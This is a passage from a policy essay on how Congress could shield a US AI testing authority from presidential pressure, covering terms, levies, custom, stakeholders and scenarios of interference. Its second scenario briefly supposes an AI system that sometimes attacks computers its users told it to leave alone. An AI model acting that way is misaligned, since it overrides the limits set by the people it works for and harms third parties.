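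| Bank-style supervisor (Conti-Brown and Werbach) | Senate-confirmed leaders with insulated staff | President | Possibly industry fees | Continuous examination | President, by replacing the leaders |
| Industry body (Thomas) | Board with staggered terms of more than 4 years | The board itself | Levy on computing power | Writes and enforces safety rules | Supervising agency, then courts |
| Google, Hassabis and Bessent plans | Little detail | Little detail | Industry | Tests before release | Supervising agency (the SEC in Bessent's plan) |
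| Stronger CAISI (OpenAI) | One director, term not specified | Not specified, but the director reports to a cabinet official | Appropriations | Mandatory tests, with no power to block | Companies, which may reject its advice |
| Unnamed agency (Anthropic) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Seeks fines and bans on new releases | Courts |
| AI Safety Commission (Lumiere) | Seven members, 14 years | President, for cause (probably invalid since June) | Fees from AI companies | Certifies models before release | Congress, by law |
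| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, no fixed term | President, at will | Appropriations | Emergency suspension of development or release | President |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Cabinet secretary, no fixed term | President, at will | Presumably appropriations | Approves or disables advanced systems | President, but only Congress could lift the ban |
| Super Intelligence Force | Serving officials, no fixed term | President, at will | Presumably existing budgets | Coordinates and recommends | President |

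## Which of the Fed's protections could an AI authority use?

Separate funding is the Fed's most useful protection for an AI authority, because Congress can copy it and the Supreme Court has accepted it. Long terms would help less, since the president could probably dismiss the authority's members at any time. Custom would give a new authority little protection at first because it takes decades to form, and investors in AI companies would often want the president to overrule the authority. Congress would therefore need other rules that keep working after a president has replaced the people in charge.

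The government's AI testing office shows what can happen without such protections. It has no fixed terms, no income of its own and no statute. By October 2026 the administration had changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Long terms

A fixed term lets an official stay when a new president takes office unless that president openly fires her, even if the law allows dismissal at will. Officials without terms usually resign when the White House changes hands. In January 2025 Trump named a new chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, a step the Supreme Court describes as customary. Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya stayed, so Trump had to fire them publicly, and the legal fight lasted fifteen months.

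After a dismissal, the president also needs the Senate to confirm a successor. The directors of the testing center did not require Senate confirmation. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. If the post had required confirmation, the White House could still have fired Burns, but it would have needed a majority of senators to confirm a permanent replacement.

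Voting rules can make the Senate's role more important. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could stop an agency from acting without a minimum number of members, or require more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI authority has seven members, no more than four of them from one party, and needs five votes to approve a system. A president who dismissed the three members from the other party would have four friendly votes, one too few. The Senate would have to confirm someone from outside the president's party before the authority could approve anything. The president could nominate a like-minded independent, and a court might object to party limits on nominations, but getting around the rule would take time.

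The same rule would not restrain a president who wanted to block systems, because empty seats would block them automatically. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules can slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

A fourteen-year term is probably too long for an AI official. Someone whose term ended in December 2026 would have joined in December 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that AI capabilities advance over months, while governments take much longer to build the institutions to regulate them. A member could learn on the job, and staff would do the testing, but expertise from 2012 would be a poor reason to keep someone in office.

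If the president can dismiss members at will, a term of five or six years gives most of the protection of a fourteen-year term. It still runs past an election, and the president still has to dismiss a member openly to remove them early. Shorter terms would give each president more seats to fill, but that matters less when the president can already create vacancies.

### Funding

The authority's income would protect it only if the money arrived without a yearly vote and without anyone having to ask for it, as the CFPB's experience showed. A small charge on AI companies' revenue, which the Treasury collected and passed on automatically, would meet both conditions. Press reports from August and September 2026, which relied on unnamed sources, put annualized revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the levy would raise:

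0.001 × ($65 billion + $70 billion) = $135 million a year

| Source of money | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| US testing center, regular appropriation | 10 |
| US testing center, with half of a two-year federal loan | 15 |
| House bill to give the center a legal basis | 20 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About 80 to 90 |
| June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | 100 |
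| Levy of 0.1 percent on two companies | 135 |

The British figure is an estimate. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American appropriation at about one-eighth of the British budget, while according to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times the American center's funding with the loan included. The figure for the June draft, $300 million over three years, comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

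The center's difficulty in getting more money shows why a levy would help. Obernolte, who sponsored the $20 million bill, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, supported increasing its funding, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources. The bill still stayed at $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed. Transformer also cites a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee sets on what new bills may authorize.

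The main weakness of the levy is that the authority would depend on two payers. Suppose it ordered OpenAI off the market with a product that brought in half the company's revenue. The levy would fall by $35 million, so the authority would lose 26 percent of its income for making a strict decision. Congress could soften this by charging the average revenue of the last three years. OpenAI's charge would then be based on

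($70 billion + $70 billion + $35 billion) ÷ 3 = $58.3 billion

and the authority would lose less than 9 percent of its income in the first year. A reserve could cover that.

Adding more companies would spread the risk further, but Google sells AI as part of products such as search, and it would be hard to say how much of the revenue from those products to count. A levy on computing power, which Thomas prefers, avoids this problem.

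Companies have other ways to put pressure on a tester. According to the Associated Press, the largest AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. A legal duty to provide money and access would be stronger than the multiyear agreements Nguyen and colleagues propose, because a company that received a bad result could not wait for the duty to expire.

More money would also help the authority recruit. Kratsios told the House committee that people who can test frontier systems can easily earn more at private companies. Congress would have to let the authority set its staff's salaries, as the Fed does, or much of the levy might go unspent.

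A larger budget may help an AI authority find more weaknesses in companies' models. Britain's institute has more than three times the American center's staff. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that the American center did. The American center may have found some too, but officials had stopped it from publishing. Neither body can make a company act on its findings, however, and a larger budget would not give it that power.

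### Custom

The Fed had legal protection long before it had a custom of independence. In 1942, seven years after the Banking Act of 1935, it agreed to hold down interest rates for the Treasury, and it regained control of them only after a public dispute in 1951. Twenty years later, Nixon still got much of what he wanted from Fed chair Arthur Burns. Presidents probably became more careful about pressuring the Fed because Paul Volcker's high interest rates brought down the inflation of the 1970s, which gave people a visible reason to value an independent Fed. Drechsel's finding that Bill Clinton contacted Fed officials far less often than Nixon did fits this explanation.

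A new AI authority would have no such success to point to. If it prevented a catastrophe by delaying a system, the public would see only the delay.

Even an old custom can end quickly when no law supports it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published its weekly medical journal for decades without political control. In early 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*, political appointees held back three studies of bird flu for weeks. They also told the agency to publish research on the health effects of wildfires, days after Trump criticized California's governor over fires in the state. Several health officials said they obeyed because they feared for their jobs. The custom protecting Fed governors broke in the same year, but governors also have legal protection, so Lisa Cook could ask a judge to keep her in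 office.

An authority could still start building a custom by publishing its results on a fixed schedule. People can defend a custom only if they notice when someone breaks it. The testing center had been issuing public reports, so members of Congress could ask why they had stopped, as they began to do in August 2026. Members had less information for questioning the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized that month. The White House had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

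### Who would lose money if a president overruled the authority?

Bondholders can lose money within minutes when a president threatens the Fed. If a president let a company sell a system that the authority had delayed, the company's shareholders would probably make money. The losers would be the people the system later harmed, and nobody could identify them in advance.

A made-up example shows why shareholders might not share the public's caution. Suppose an early release would earn a company $1 billion, but has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the company went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose at most the $10 billion that the company was worth. The expected results would be:

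shareholders: $1 billion − 5% × $10 billion = +$0.5 billion

everyone together: $1 billion − 5% × $100 billion = −$4 billion

The shareholders would cheer a president who allowed the release.

They can also lose enormous sums when something threatens an AI company. In November 2026 the chip maker Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump lobbied the board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. Trump may have had other reasons to intervene, but an AI authority whose order caused even a small part of such a loss should expect pressure from the White House. In September Trump had already dismissed calls for regulation, saying strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported.

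Insurers might object to a reckless release if they had agreed to pay for the damage, but they can also decline to cover it. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Congress could require developers to carry insurance and allow insurers to refuse any system that had failed its tests. Even with a president's approval, a company would then need an insurer before it could release a system. But if no insurer would cover any frontier system, the requirement would become a ban that Congress had not intended.

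Large customers have more reason to complain about a delay than about a hasty release. When the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, the customer that went to court wanted them restored. Customers also care about price, and Straight Arrow News reports that American companies were increasingly turning to cheaper Chinese models. A hospital or bank might insist on a system that had passed the authority's tests, especially if its own regulator asked, but it would be more likely to do so when renewing a contract than on the day a president intervened.

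Lenders should be more cautious than shareholders. A bank earns the same interest whether a new system sells well or extremely well, but it may lose its money if an accident bankrupts the company. The bank could require early repayment if the company released a system that had failed the authority's tests. The contract would have to refer to the test result rather than to whether the release was legal, since a presidential override would make it legal. However, many lenders to AI companies have financed data centers, and they might prefer not to ask for such a clause because the borrowers need sales to repay them.

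Allied governments could make overriding the American authority expensive by keeping the AI system in question out of their markets, but they would first have to trust the authority. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies fund, so they recommend giving allies seats in it.

Allies are more useful as a second source of test results. If Britain's institute has tested the same system, an American president cannot suppress its findings. But American companies give British testers access voluntarily, and the US government could try to block it. The June order, as written, covered every foreign national, including British officials.

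None of these groups would react as quickly or as visibly as currency and bond traders do. Compulsory insurance would come closest, because an insurer would have to price the danger before the release.

### Substitutes for protection from removal

Even if the president can replace the members of an AI authority, Congress can still impose duties that courts will enforce against whoever holds the job. A law could require the authority to test every system above a certain size within 60 days and publish a rating. The CFPB rulings show that judges will enforce such duties against an unwilling director. However, while the judges could require Russell Vought to request funding, they could not make him regulate energetically.

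A deadline helps most when something happens automatically after it passes. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes such a rule in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee punished for reporting a danger would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not made a final decision after 180 days. A hostile department could still make a hasty decision on day 179, but it would have to state its position.

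Somebody also needs the right to sue when the authority neglects its duties. Federal courts hear lawsuits only from people who have suffered a particular harm, so Congress cannot give that right to everyone. It could entitle state attorneys general to receive each test result as part of their work protecting consumers. A state that did not receive a result could then claim a harm of its own. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that they said the law required a lobbying group to disclose, although its more recent decisions have been stricter about what counts as harm.

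States would need experts to understand what they received. Asterisk proposes a network of technical advisers at the Federal Trade Commission to help the states. Since June 2026 the president has been able to dismiss that commission's members at will, so a president who disliked a state's lawsuit might be able to withdraw the help.

Congress could also require the president to give reasons for dismissing a member. *Cook* offers little support for this requirement on its own. The National Constitution Center explains that the Court faulted Trump for not letting Cook argue her case, but she had a right to stay unless he showed cause, and a member without that right would have nothing to argue about. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, is a closer model. A president may dismiss them but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed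 reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without doing so. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A law for an AI authority could say that a dismissal has no effect until the 30 days have passed, though after *Slaughter* a president would probably argue that even this short delay was unconstitutional.

The scientists who run the tests may need protection more than the members do. Ordinary civil service rules prevent the government from dismissing most career staff without a reason, but an administration can weaken those rules. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to move career employees in "policy-influencing" jobs into a category with fewer rights, and the government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. That category might well include a scientist whose results could delay a release. Congress would have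 to protect testers explicitly in the authority's statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may have put civil service protections in doubt too.

Protection from dismissal would not stop a president from moving the testers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the testing center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the center more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. A statute could address this by specifying who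 may give the testers instructions and requiring those instructions in writing.

A president has less control over tests done outside the executive branch. Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, as Asterisk recommends, and have it examine AI systems and publish its findings. Even after *Slaughter*, Congress could probably protect the office's leaders. Congress could also subpoena information from companies, though enforcing a subpoena can take longer than a company needs to release a model.

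Private auditors are another possibility. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make the largest developers hire an auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. Companies that did not comply would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, and the president could dismiss that official. The law could protect auditors from retaliation by making licenses last several years and letting only a court cancel them early.

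*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes copying the Fed's protections inside AI companies. A company's safety team would have its own funding, report to the board and be hard for the chief executive to fire. The Supreme Court's limits on protecting officials from being fired would not apply, because the team would work for a company. But the team's independence would depend on the strength of the board. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone.

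### A president wants a test finding withdrawn

Suppose the authority finds that a new system can break into hospital networks, and the company plans to release it in two weeks. A White House official calls the authority's chair and asks her to withdraw the finding. Her fixed term means she has no reason to resign, but the president can dismiss her that afternoon. The levy keeps paying the staff, but that makes little difference over two weeks. Dismissing her would break no custom, and the company's share price may rise in response.

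Something similar happened in June 2026, when Cairncross and other officials told the testing center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing. OpenAI and other companies defended it, perhaps because they preferred civilian testers they knew to security officials who might delay their products. Despite this support, the center had still not resumed publication in November.

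The chair would be in a stronger position if others already had the finding. A law could require the testers to send each finding to the company and the congressional intelligence committees on the day they signed it, and to publish a rating ten days later unless a court stopped them. The president could still dismiss the chair, but her successor could not recall the copies. The testers would also need a rule against classifying a rating merely because it was embarrassing.

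A president who understood this rule would intervene earlier, by telling the testers to choose an easier test or to leave hospital networks out. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug companies that hid disappointing trials, and part of the solution was to make companies register each trial before it began. The authority could likewise file its list of planned tests with Congress before it received the system, so that anyone could see if a test later went missing.

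The White House might also be right to dispute the finding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI testing, told the Associated Press that evaluators who look only at an AI agent's final answer can miss serious mistakes along the way. The testers should record every step the system took, so a second laboratory can check the result. If the president's objection was sound, that laboratory could confirm it without anyone having to withdraw the first report.

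### The Defense Department calls a delayed system urgent

In the second case, the authority delays a system for 60 days because the system sometimes attacks computers that its users told it to leave alone. The authority may be right to delay it, but the defense secretary may also be right in saying that the system finds weaknesses in military networks faster than any other and that an adversary will soon have one like it.

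The president would have much stronger grounds for intervening here than in the first case, and more ways to do it. Dismissing the members would not lift the delay if the law required five votes to end it. But the president could order the armed forces to use the system anyway, and a court would be reluctant to interfere with a military decision.

The authority would also struggle to get decision-makers to listen. According to Transformer, the testing center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June order took the model offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. Advisers, business leaders and cabinet members with access to Trump fought over what to do. A national security memorandum from the same month discussed threats from AI and mentioned security officials, but not the center. None of the leaders announced for the Super Intelligence Force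 runs the testing center, though one is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Congress could avoid much of this conflict by letting the authority delay only sales to the public. The Defense Department could use the system on its own responsibility after it received the test results and named an official who accepted the risk. Anthropic divided access to Mythos and Fable in much the same way. The department would get the tool it urgently needed, and the authority would have 60 days to see whether the company could fix the problem.

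This would not work if the president also wanted the public release, for instance to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. The president would then have to use whatever public override the law allowed. Members of Congress could ask why a tool the military needed had to be sold to everyone, which is easier for them to judge than whether the military needed it.

If a company obeyed the authority and refused to hurry, the Defense Department could punish it by canceling its contracts. According to Straight Arrow News, the department cut off Anthropic in February 2026 when the company would not relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress could forbid the government to penalize developers for following the authority's orders, and let them sue if the government did. A developer that sued would not have to persuade a judge to limit the president's power over his own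 officials, as a dismissed member of the authority would.
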